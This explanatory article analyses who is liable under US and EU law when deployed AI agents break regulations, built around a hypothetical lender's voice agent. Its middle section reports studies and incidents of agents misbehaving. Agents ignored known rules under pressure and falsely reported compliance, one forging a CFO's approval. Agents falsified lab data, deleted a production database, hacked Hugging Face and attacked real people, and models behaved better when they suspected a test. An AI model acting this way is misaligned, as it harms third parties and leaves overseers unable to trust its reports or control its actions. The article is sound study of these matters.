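# Who is legally at fault when a deployed AI agent violates a regulation: US and EU law

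## What counts as a violation by an AI agent, and who could answer for it?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, without a person approving each step. If an agent breaks a rule, the law has to determine who is liable. Companies now use agents to contact customers, trade, buy supplies and file reports. Legislators regulated this work long before software could do it, and wrote most of the rules with human staff in mind.

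Neither the United States nor the European Union has replaced those rules with a general law on agents. The EU assigns responsibility according to companies' roles, as Hennis explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026). The Trump administration is relying on the threat of lawsuits under existing law. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that legal experts think this law may fall short, and that nobody can yet say whether a model's builder or the business using it would be held responsible.

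A violation by an AI agent starts with an event that a rule forbids, such as a call to someone who refused calls or a false figure in a filing. For the event to be someone's violation, a court or regulator has to treat it as the act of a person or company. Many rules also require a finding that this person or company had a certain state of mind. Treating an act or a state of mind as the company's own is called attribution.

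### Three companies and 10,000 phone calls

Suppose a consumer lender buys a voice agent from a software company, gives the agent its customer list and tells it to increase loan sales. The agent phones 10,000 people who had opted out of marketing calls. Nobody at the lender ordered those particular calls.

Three companies were involved in them. The developer trained the underlying AI model. The vendor built the voice agent on that model and sold it to businesses. The lender is the deployer, which means it uses the agent in its own business. One company can fill more than one of these roles. The EU AI Act, the Union's main statute on AI, also uses the term "provider" for whoever develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and markets it under its own name. A provider can therefore be the developer, the vendor or both.

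Each company controls a different part of what the agent does. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent that handles a customer complaint. An employee asks for a draft reply. The employer has connected the software to customer records and outgoing email, and the firm that built the application has set it to send emails without confirmation. If private information leaks, no single instruction explains why. Control over the lender's calls is divided in the same way. The lender chose the goal and supplied the list, the vendor decided whether the agent must check for opt-outs before it dials, and the developer trained the model that picks the next action.

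In the United States, the lender owes damages under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bars marketing calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice to people who have not consented or have withdrawn consent by opting out. The Federal Communications Commission, which administers the statute, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial voices. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, trial courts may interpret the statute for themselves, but they seem unlikely to disagree on this point. Each person who got a call can sue for $500 per call, or for actual losses if those are larger. A court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 per call if the defendant broke the law willfully or knowingly. At one call per person, the lender owes $5 million, or up to $15 million if the court raises the award.

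The same calls to people in the EU breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anyone may object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lender with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum is 80 million. The data protection authority sets the actual fine within that limit according to how serious the breach was. The US sum, by contrast, grows with each call and goes to the people who sue.

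### Why the agent is not the defendant

Nobody can sue or prosecute the voice agent, because neither US nor EU law treats software as a legal person. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. An agent has no money to pay a fine and would lose nothing if convicted.

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. In the common law, the judge-made law that the US inherited from England, agency is a relationship between persons. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the most authoritative summary of the subject: one person agrees that another person shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot give that consent. Scholars have argued about personhood for AI at least since an article by Lawrence Solum in 1992, but granting it would still leave a practical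 problem. Kolt warns that the usual means of keeping a human agent in line (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) might not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If they don't, the law has to apply them to the companies that develop and deploy it.

### Whose act was it, and whose mental state counts?

Every later case turns on these two questions, and it is easy to run them together.

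Deciding who committed the act means choosing among the companies involved. The lender can argue that the vendor's product misdialed, the vendor can argue that the lender supplied a list full of people who had opted out, and both can blame the developer's model. US employers are legally responsible for what their employees do at work, but whether that rule extends to software is disputed.

Even if a court treats the calls as the lender's act, it still has to decide what the lender knew, and a company knows things only through people. A sales manager may have known the target, a technician may have known that nobody had connected the opt-out list, and the agent's log may have recorded each opt-out next to each call. Quite possibly, no human ever put these facts together.

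A real incident separates the two questions more clearly than the lender's case does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so it had no customer or supplier to blame. At a Senate hearing that autumn, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would "read like a criminal indictment". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why no indictment follows. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Justice Department guidance directs prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. No human at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone's systems without permission.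 Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a charge.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its agents could do this, and that after the second or third, a repeat is at a minimum "knowing". The argument has force, but it seems to prove something slightly different from what the guidance requires. A company that has seen agents break out before knows that it may happen again, but that doesn't mean it knows when an agent is inside a particular stranger's computer. Running a known risk is usually recklessness, which may not be enough for liability under a statute that requires knowledge or intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, described the resulting gap to Bloomberg, in remarks that Stanciuc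 relays, saying that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

### The ladder of mental states

The size of that gap depends on the state of mind the rule requires, which ranges from none to full intent, with several levels in between.

| Mental state | What the plaintiff or authority must show | A rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
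| None (strict liability) | The forbidden event happened and was the defendant's act | The basic $500 per artificial-voice call |
| Negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable company would | GDPR fines, at a minimum |
| Recklessness | The defendant was aware of a serious risk and went ahead | US private suits for securities fraud, in the federal appeals courts |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of the relevant facts | The increase to $1,500 per call |
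| Intent | The defendant meant to do the forbidden thing | Unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |

At the top of the table, the agent's autonomy hardly matters. The lender owes its $5 million regardless of what anyone there intended or knew, provided the calls were the lender's act. The other $10 million depends on state of mind. Some courts require only that the defendant meant to place the call, while others require that it knew the facts that made the call unlawful. Both tests are hard to apply to a voice agent, since no human chose to place any of these calls individually.

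Lawmakers who want to close the gap can move a rule toward strict liability, and two proposals in Congress do this to different degrees. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers responsible unless they reasonably restrict their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence standard. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as also covering the operators of agents and imposing both criminal and civil liability. Under Representative Lori Trahan's draft, as Stanciuc summarizes it, developers would be strictly liable, so they would answer for harm even if they took reasonable care.

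The type of sanction is a separate question from the mental state a rule requires. A civil sanction is money that a private plaintiff or a public agency wins in court, like the $500 per call. A regulator imposes an administrative sanction itself, subject to court review, as with most GDPR fines. Criminal sanctions need a prosecutor and a much higher standard of proof. They usually require proof of knowledge or intent, but US food and drug law punishes some offenses without proof of fault.

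### What regulators say about autonomy

On September 25, 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, challenged the excuse that an agent acted by itself. At a Reuters event in Austin, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as quoted in Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but the audit trails then showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the person who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

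A conference speech does not bind courts, and Hennis and Brinsa both stress that Ferguson announced no rule. But the agency's interest is real. Five days after the speech, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, already sees the remark about audit trails as a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need logs of who authorized each task and with what permissions and limits. That prediction may prove right, but one speech is weak support for it.

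Ferguson's account of the facts is harder to accept as it stands. He says the agents followed instructions, while Johnson reports that no human even suggested the hacks. Both can be true if people gave the agents a general task and nobody chose the victim. But then "instructed" is being used very broadly, and the hammer is a poor comparison because the person using a hammer chooses what to hit. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. Like "raise sales," that instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may use any means or must observe limits the user never stated.

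Agents can also act against their instructions. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem. According to Brinsa, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. Since no one told the agent to delete the database, it is more useful to ask who gave it access. That was PocketOS, which had left the token within reach, and perhaps the cloud platform, which did not require a second confirmation.

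Officials of the same administration also disagree about which company to pursue. Ferguson would pursue whoever uses the tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that same month that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In the lender's case, Ferguson's approach would lead to the lender, and Bessent's to the two companies upstream. Hennis notes that Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, although Ferguson's reasoning applies just as well to a deployer's own staff. Ferguson's record suggests some reluctance to pursue companies upstream. Brinsa recounts that in a 2024 dissent in the case of Rytr, an AI writing service, Ferguson argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to break the law.

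British regulators use nearly the opposite vocabulary. The UK is outside the EU, but its data protection law descends from the GDPR. Its competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). A DRCF foresight paper describes AI as changing from a tool into "an agent that acts on behalf of users". The paper grades autonomy in five levels, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, with the last two still largely theoretical. In April 2026 the forum warned that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

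The different vocabulary has not led to leniency. The data protection regulator, the ICO, warned in October that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO* (2026). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement that all four regulators published on October 30, sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. A letter to ministers from the DRCF (2026) followed on November 16 and set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. However, a lender's sales caller is not obviously a personal AI agent. Applying existing law also raises the questions of act and mental state again, and any of the three companies could still be at fault.

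Ferguson's view also creates a problem for enforcers that he did not mention. If the agent is a tool, the act is easy to attribute to whoever used it, but knowledge is harder to attribute to anyone, because a tool knows nothing. Suppose the voice agent recorded in its log before every call that the customer had opted out. If an employee had written that note, a court could well treat it as the lender's knowledge. If a tool wrote it, the note is only a line in a file that nobody at the lender has read, and the lender has a decent argument that it owes $5 million rather than $15 million.

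## How often do AI agents break rules, and what do their records show?

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that agents quite often leave records like a log that notes an opt-out next to every unlawful call. The experiments also give some idea of how often agents break rules, which matters because a finding of negligence depends partly on what the company could have foreseen.

Nobody seems to have published a violation rate for agents in real businesses; the rates that exist come from simulations. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases cannot be used to calculate a rate because nobody counted the runs that went well.

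### Buying toner under an environmental rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes the simulation closest to an everyday compliance problem. Twelve AI models each played the purchasing assistant of a fictional company and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, mentioned a state environmental rule on purchases above $1,000. To comply, the agent had to pick a supplier with an environmental certificate. The three uncertified suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered later and sold worse cartridges.

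The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures overstate how often the agents broke a binding rule, because a third of the combinations described the rule as "not mandatory". When the prompt required certified suppliers without qualification and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials.

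Mentioning a small fine made some models comply less often. The researchers added to the same command that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the price gap between the cheapest certified supplier and the cheapest uncertified one. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Five models did not change. The other five dropped by less, and some of that may be chance, since there were only 25 trials per combination. When the fine was large and an audit likely, Gemini went back to 100%. So a lender that tells its voice agent about the $500 per call to make it comply could make it comply less often.

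Deadlines reduced compliance the most. When the rule was worded neutrally, the fine was small and the employee was in a hurry, no model complied in more than 9% of trials, although several had done badly in that setting even without the deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asks brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but no other model got above 45%.

### Rules in the company's documents

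In the toner experiment the rule was in the prompt, but companies keep most of their rules in manuals and in the software their staff use. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes seven simulated organizations with staff directories, internal documents and chat, and 97 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. Some tasks involved contacts who had opted out of messages, which is very similar to the lender's case.

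The researchers ran twelve open models (ones anyone can download) 13,968 times in all. In one version of each task the user stated the rule, and in another the agent had to find it in an internal document. The researchers also told some agents "don't stop until it's fully done" and used software to send them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

Agents pushed to persist broke rules found in documents in 43.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% when the user had stated the rule. Without that push, the rates were 32.2% and 4.7%. The gap was smallest for messages to outsiders, at 17 percentage points without the push. A lender that leaves its opt-out rule in the compliance manual is probably taking a larger risk than one that writes it into the agent's instructions.

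Individual models varied widely around these averages. With persistence, violations of document rules ranged from 1.0% of runs for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Yet gpt-oss-120b was among the most compliant models in the toner experiment. Compliance on one kind of task is evidently a poor predictor of compliance on another, and a company that relied on the toner result would have greatly underestimated how often gpt-oss-120b breaks document rules.

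The tasks were also harsher than most real work. Everyone who could approve an exception was away, and the agent could not send a colleague a request, so the only lawful choice was to stop with the work unfinished. The 43.6% rate therefore applies to situations in which the goal and the rule conflict, and nobody knows how often deployed agents face them.

### Sales targets, bosses and newer models

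Neither experiment included OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) covers both companies in a revised version of its test. The revised test's 40 tasks give the agent a performance target that it often cannot reach honestly. In one task, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 and recorded this as "data quality corrections".

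Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violation in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed violations in 21.2% of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%, and nine of the twelve models had rates of 25% or more. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5. A vendor that swaps in a newer model can therefore change how often a product breaks the law after the customer has tested it. AI models judged these runs without a human check, and the researchers warn against using the results to estimate failure rates in deployment.

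In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked more directly from legal texts. They used software to extract 847 rules from the GDPR, the EU AI Act, China's data protection law and several security standards, then tested teams of agents under simultaneous pressure from a boss and a deadline. Weighted by severity, the teams followed between 18.2% and 52.1% of the rules, depending on the model. Without pressure, six of the models had followed 94% to 99%. However, most of the models are now old, and the study identifies GDPR violations using software's interpretation of the law, which may differ from a court's.

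The best source for current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

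Cheating on a task is different from breaking the law, and Gray Swan does not equate them. But even the lowest of these rates would be expensive at scale. If the lender's agent wrongly phoned 0.8% of the 10,000 people who had opted out, the lender would owe 80 people $500 each, or $40,000 in total. This estimate assumes that the agent errs at random. If the agent never checked the opt-out list, it could call all 10,000 people, and the lender would owe $5 million.

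### How much depends on the deployer

A court deciding who was at fault may learn more from how rates differ between conditions than from any single rate, because the same model can behave well or badly depending on its surroundings, including other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that they copy cheating from one another, often even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". The table shows this result alongside those of other researchers who changed the agents' conditions. The figures from Zhao's team are shares of rules broken, weighted by severity, and the rest are shares of runs or agents.

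| What changed | Study | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invoked a senior executive's authority | Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 | 0.9% | 59.8% |
| The agent worked in a hierarchical team instead of alone | Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 27.9% | 61.5% |
| The agent prepared a journal submission instead of a grant renewal | Li and colleagues, average across models | 4.5% | 66.7% |
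| The agent had earlier seen a teammate's cheat succeed | Vaid | 32% | 70% |
| The prompt mentioned a fine against another company | Okamoto and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 8% |

The deployer controls most of these conditions. The lender writes the instructions, decides where its rules are kept, sets the sales target and chooses which staff may talk to the agent. After these experiments, it would have trouble arguing that a violation was unforeseeable behavior by another company's model, at least if it had set a hard target and left the opt-out rule in a manual.

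The vendor may also bear some responsibility. It usually chooses the model and decides whether one agent or a team does the work, and it may have built in the push to persist. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, part of that push came from the agent software's default prompt, and half of the added violations happened before the software had sent any agent back to work. A lender that buys a finished product may never see such a prompt, which would make it hard to blame the lender for it.

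### What an agent's log contains

The log of an agent's run is mostly a transcript. It typically contains the instructions, the agent's commands to its tools, what the tools returned (including the text of any document the agent opened), the reasoning the model wrote between steps, and a final report to the user. The tools may also keep their own record of the commands they carried out. Lee and colleagues used the tools' records and the state of the system afterwards to decide whether a violation had occurred, and the transcripts to find out how it happened.

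Researchers counted 1,016 violations of document rules by persistent agents. In 98.3% of them, the rule had appeared in the transcript before the agent first used a work tool. To check whether the agents had noticed the rules, the researchers had another model examine a sample of the transcripts. In 87 of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted. The agents usually went ahead because of the user's goal.

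In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and likewise found that the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. When nobody put extra pressure on the agent, the reasoning left out the rule more often, in 7% to 27% of violations depending on the model. The models that complied most often did not always leave the clearest records.

An agent's final report is the part of its record that a busy manager is most likely to read, and it is the least reliable part. Lee and colleagues had the judge model examine the reports after 178 violations. Sixty falsely claimed compliance, 49 described the action without calling it a violation, and only 67 disclosed the violation, mostly with a justification. In one run, an agent had to submit a regulatory return that still lacked the chief financial officer's signature. It added a false note that the officer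 had approved the return by email, submitted the return, and reported the approval as fact. Commercial models may be no more candid. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

So a plaintiff who obtains the lender's full logs may well find the opt-out rule in them, perhaps in the agent's own words. Whether that counts as knowledge by the lender is a separate legal question. Saying that the agent "knew" also requires care, because written reasoning doesn't prove what drove a choice. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own violations afterwards, and most rated well over half of them unethical,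 but those ratings don't establish what a model took into account when it acted.

The logs also affect what the lender could have found out. With persistence, the median transcript in the experiment by Lee and colleagues ran to 169 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short book. No compliance department will read thousands of those, but software can search them for calls to people on the opt-out list. Questioning the agent can also help. When Okamoto and colleagues had an employee ask the agent to double-check an unlawful choice, it often switched to a lawful one. Companies also commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

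### Agents that suspect a test

Apart from the catalogue of incidents, all the evidence so far comes from tests. A test predicts what an agent will do with real customers only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and the newest models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 more aware of their situation than the company's other recent models.

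Models seem to behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic discloses little about how large the effect is or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it look much better behaved than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very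 tentative.

During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation.

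Okamoto and colleagues ran their trials in an ordinary workplace chat to keep the models from detecting a test, and a careful company can do something similar with realistic customer records. Even so, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the lender's agent calls opted-out customers during a trial, the lender can hardly claim later that it had no warning about the real calls. If the agent makes a thousand trial calls without a mistake, it may reliably follow opt-outs, or it may have done so only because it detected that the customers were not real.

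## Does a US company answer for its AI agent as it would for an employee?

If a human salesperson had phoned the 10,000 people who had opted out, the lender would clearly be liable. Under a rule called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), US employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The rule is the best-known form of vicarious liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to that person.

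To hold a company liable for an employee's act, a plaintiff or prosecutor has to show that the employee committed a wrong, that it fell within the scope of the job, and that the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The teaching site Open Casebook quotes the civil version from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which covers an employee who "commits a tort while acting within the scope of employment". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. The benefit requirement is more explicit in criminal law. The *Thompson Memo* (Thompson, 2003) states that federal prosecutors must establish both scope and intent to benefit the company to convict it of an employee's crime.

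Courts interpret both elements broadly. *4.5 Agent*, a model civil jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, extends scope to duties that the company assigned only implicitly. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020) cites a 1998 decision against Sun-Diamond, a growers' cooperative, in which a potential gain for the cooperative satisfied the benefit element even though the employee's scheme also harmed it.

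### When the employee disobeys

The leading criminal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund 5 cents of that to keep a customer from shipping by water. Such refunds were a crime under the Elkins Act of 1903. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that its directors and shareholders had never authorized a crime and that the fine punished innocent shareholders.

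The justices upheld the fine. Companies already owed damages for what employees did at work, even "against the express orders of the principal", and the justices thought criminal punishment went "only a step farther". They noted that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the railroads kept the profit. The Elkins Act said that an employee's act counted as the railroad's, so the justices did not have to decide what happens when a statute is silent. But they also attributed the managers' knowledge and intent to the railroad, and later courts relied on the opinion in cases about many other crimes.

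Forbidding an act does little to protect a company from liability for it, as the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) illustrates. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, asked their suppliers to help pay for attracting conventions and agreed to buy less from those who refused. Such a boycott violates the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. One hotel company, Western International Hotels, had twice told its purchasing agent not to take part. He threatened a supplier anyway, and testified that he did so out of personal anger.

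The court upheld the company's conviction. It reasoned that when owners press for profit, general orders to obey the law are "the least likely to be taken seriously". A company that gives such orders must also enforce them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The decision concerned only the Sherman Act, but other appeals courts have since applied the same rule more widely. (Whether a serious compliance program earns a company any credit is a separate matter.)

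If the lender's voice agent were an employee, its calls would meet every element. Phoning customers was its whole job, the calls were for selling the lender's loans, and an order to respect opt-outs would be no defense. The court's remark about general orders also seems to apply to software. In the toner experiment, when the employee was in a hurry, adding an instruction to follow all laws brought only one model back to full compliance.

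### Why the rule does not reach software

Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing, and software cannot be a wrongdoer because it has no legal duties to breach. In a comment that Kolt quotes, the Restatement states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Another model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Liability of Corporations*, does not include software either. It tells jurors that a corporation "can only act through its employees, agents, directors, or officers".

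*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) gives two deaths as examples of the resulting gap. In 2015 an assembly robot at a car plant entered an area where it was not supposed to be and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not argue that any of them had killed her, so he had to look for some earlier careless act. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

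Neither death is as strong evidence as Diamantis suggests. US workers generally cannot sue their employer over an accident at work, so Holbrook's husband would have had to sue the suppliers even if a human had been to blame. In Herzberg's case, a human monitor was in the car and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Still, Diamantis is right that someone injured by a machine must usually reconstruct an earlier human mistake made somewhere else.

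Scholars disagree about whether the Restatement's comment should stand. Kolt points out that it dates from 2006, that the words "at present" leave it open to revision, and that it cites only one article and omits earlier work on the other side. Critics add that agency law has always dealt with agents who use their discretion and sometimes disobey, as AI agents do. The criticism has had no visible effect so far. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, sees no inclination among courts or legislatures to treat AI as a legal agent.

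If the voice agent is a tool, the lender is still responsible for what it does, because someone who acts through a tool is acting personally. An employee of the lender switched the agent on and gave it a customer list and a sales target. This is harsher than respondeat superior in one respect, because the lender cannot argue that its tool acted outside the scope of employment. Petrin warns that treating AI systems as tools may become less convincing as they grow harder to predict. This approach also attributes only the act to the lender, not the knowledge that some rules require.

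### Rules that bind the company directly

The simplest way around the obstacle is to use a rule that doesn't require a guilty employee, such as the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's provision for basic damages of $500 per call. Congress wrote that statute with machines that dialed and talked by themselves in mind, so it would be odd to excuse a caller because a machine took part in the call. A court would only need to find that the lender made the calls or is legally responsible for whoever did.

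The lender's best defense is probably that the vendor made the calls. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered apps that text invitations to their users' contacts. It treated the app's maker as the caller when the app chose the recipients and sent the texts with little control by the user, and the user as the caller when the user decided whether to send invitations, to whom and when. The lender chose the list and the goal, which suggests that it is the caller. But if the agent runs on the vendor's servers and decides by itself whom to call and when, the vendor may be a caller too.

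Even then the lender might have to pay, as the satellite television company Dish Network did. Dish sold subscriptions partly through independent retailers, who phoned people across the country and entered orders directly in Dish's system. In *United States v. Dish Network*, a federal judge found in 2017 that Dish, its contractors and its retailers had made more than 66 million unlawful calls, and imposed $280 million in penalties, or about $4 per call. Dish's contracts called the retailers independent contractors, but the judge found that they were Dish's agents. An appeals court upheld that finding in 2020 but ordered a new calculation of the penalty, and Dish settled for $210 million.

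Private plaintiffs recovered much more per call. In a class action over about 51,000 calls by one of these retailers, a jury awarded $400 per call. The judge tripled the award to $61 million because Dish had ignored repeated warnings about the retailer.

After *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's 2013 ruling that a seller can be liable for its telemarketers' calls under ordinary agency law, but they have good reasons to reach the same result. Courts presume that Congress includes ordinary vicarious liability when it creates a right to sue for a tort, and in 2016 the Supreme Court said it had no cause to question the FCC's view. Much of the government's case against Dish also relied on a separate Federal Trade Commission telemarketing rule, which *McLaughlin* did not concern. Courts are more likely to depart from the FCC's 2015 ruling on apps,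 because the FCC reached it by weighing factors that a judge may weigh differently.

The Dish cases also show that the legal agent can be a company rather than the program. A vendor can agree to act for the lender, and one that runs the whole calling campaign resembles Dish's retailers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has let a similar theory proceed against a vendor of hiring software. A vendor that only licenses software does not act on the lender's behalf in this sense, but then the lender is running the AI agent itself and seems to have made the calls.

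### Carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent

A company can also be liable for its own negligence. Kolt quotes a separate section of the Restatement, under which a principal is liable for harm caused by carelessness "in selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent", and suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A court could find negligence without this analogy, since a company can be negligent with a tool as well as with an employee. The lender might have been careless if it bought an agent that doesn't check for opt-outs, left the opt-out rule in a manual, or never searched the call logs.

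Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behavior is hard to predict. The 2026 experiments reduce this problem, because a lender can now foresee that its agent will wrongly call some customers, even if it cannot foresee which ones. That is probably enough to meet the foreseeability requirement.

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), applied this kind of reasoning to a chatbot. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page of the website said he could not, and the airline refused to pay.

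Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The airline had to pay the passenger, Moffatt, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

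The decision does not bind any US court, and the airline's argument was unusually weak. Employers are liable for what their human representatives tell customers, so the defense would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. The case is more useful as an example of what courts examine. Petrin reviews US and Canadian cases and finds that judges look at what the organization did, including how it designed and controlled the system and on what terms it delegated decisions, rather than at whether the AI did wrong.

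For the people the lender's agent called, negligence law is a poor substitute for the telephone statute. US courts seldom award damages for carelessness that causes only annoyance, or only financial loss to a stranger. Moffatt, by contrast, was a customer who had relied on the airline's advice. An unwanted sales call usually wastes only a few minutes, for which the person called can recover $500 under the statute but probably nothing in negligence.

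### Statutes that rule out blaming the AI

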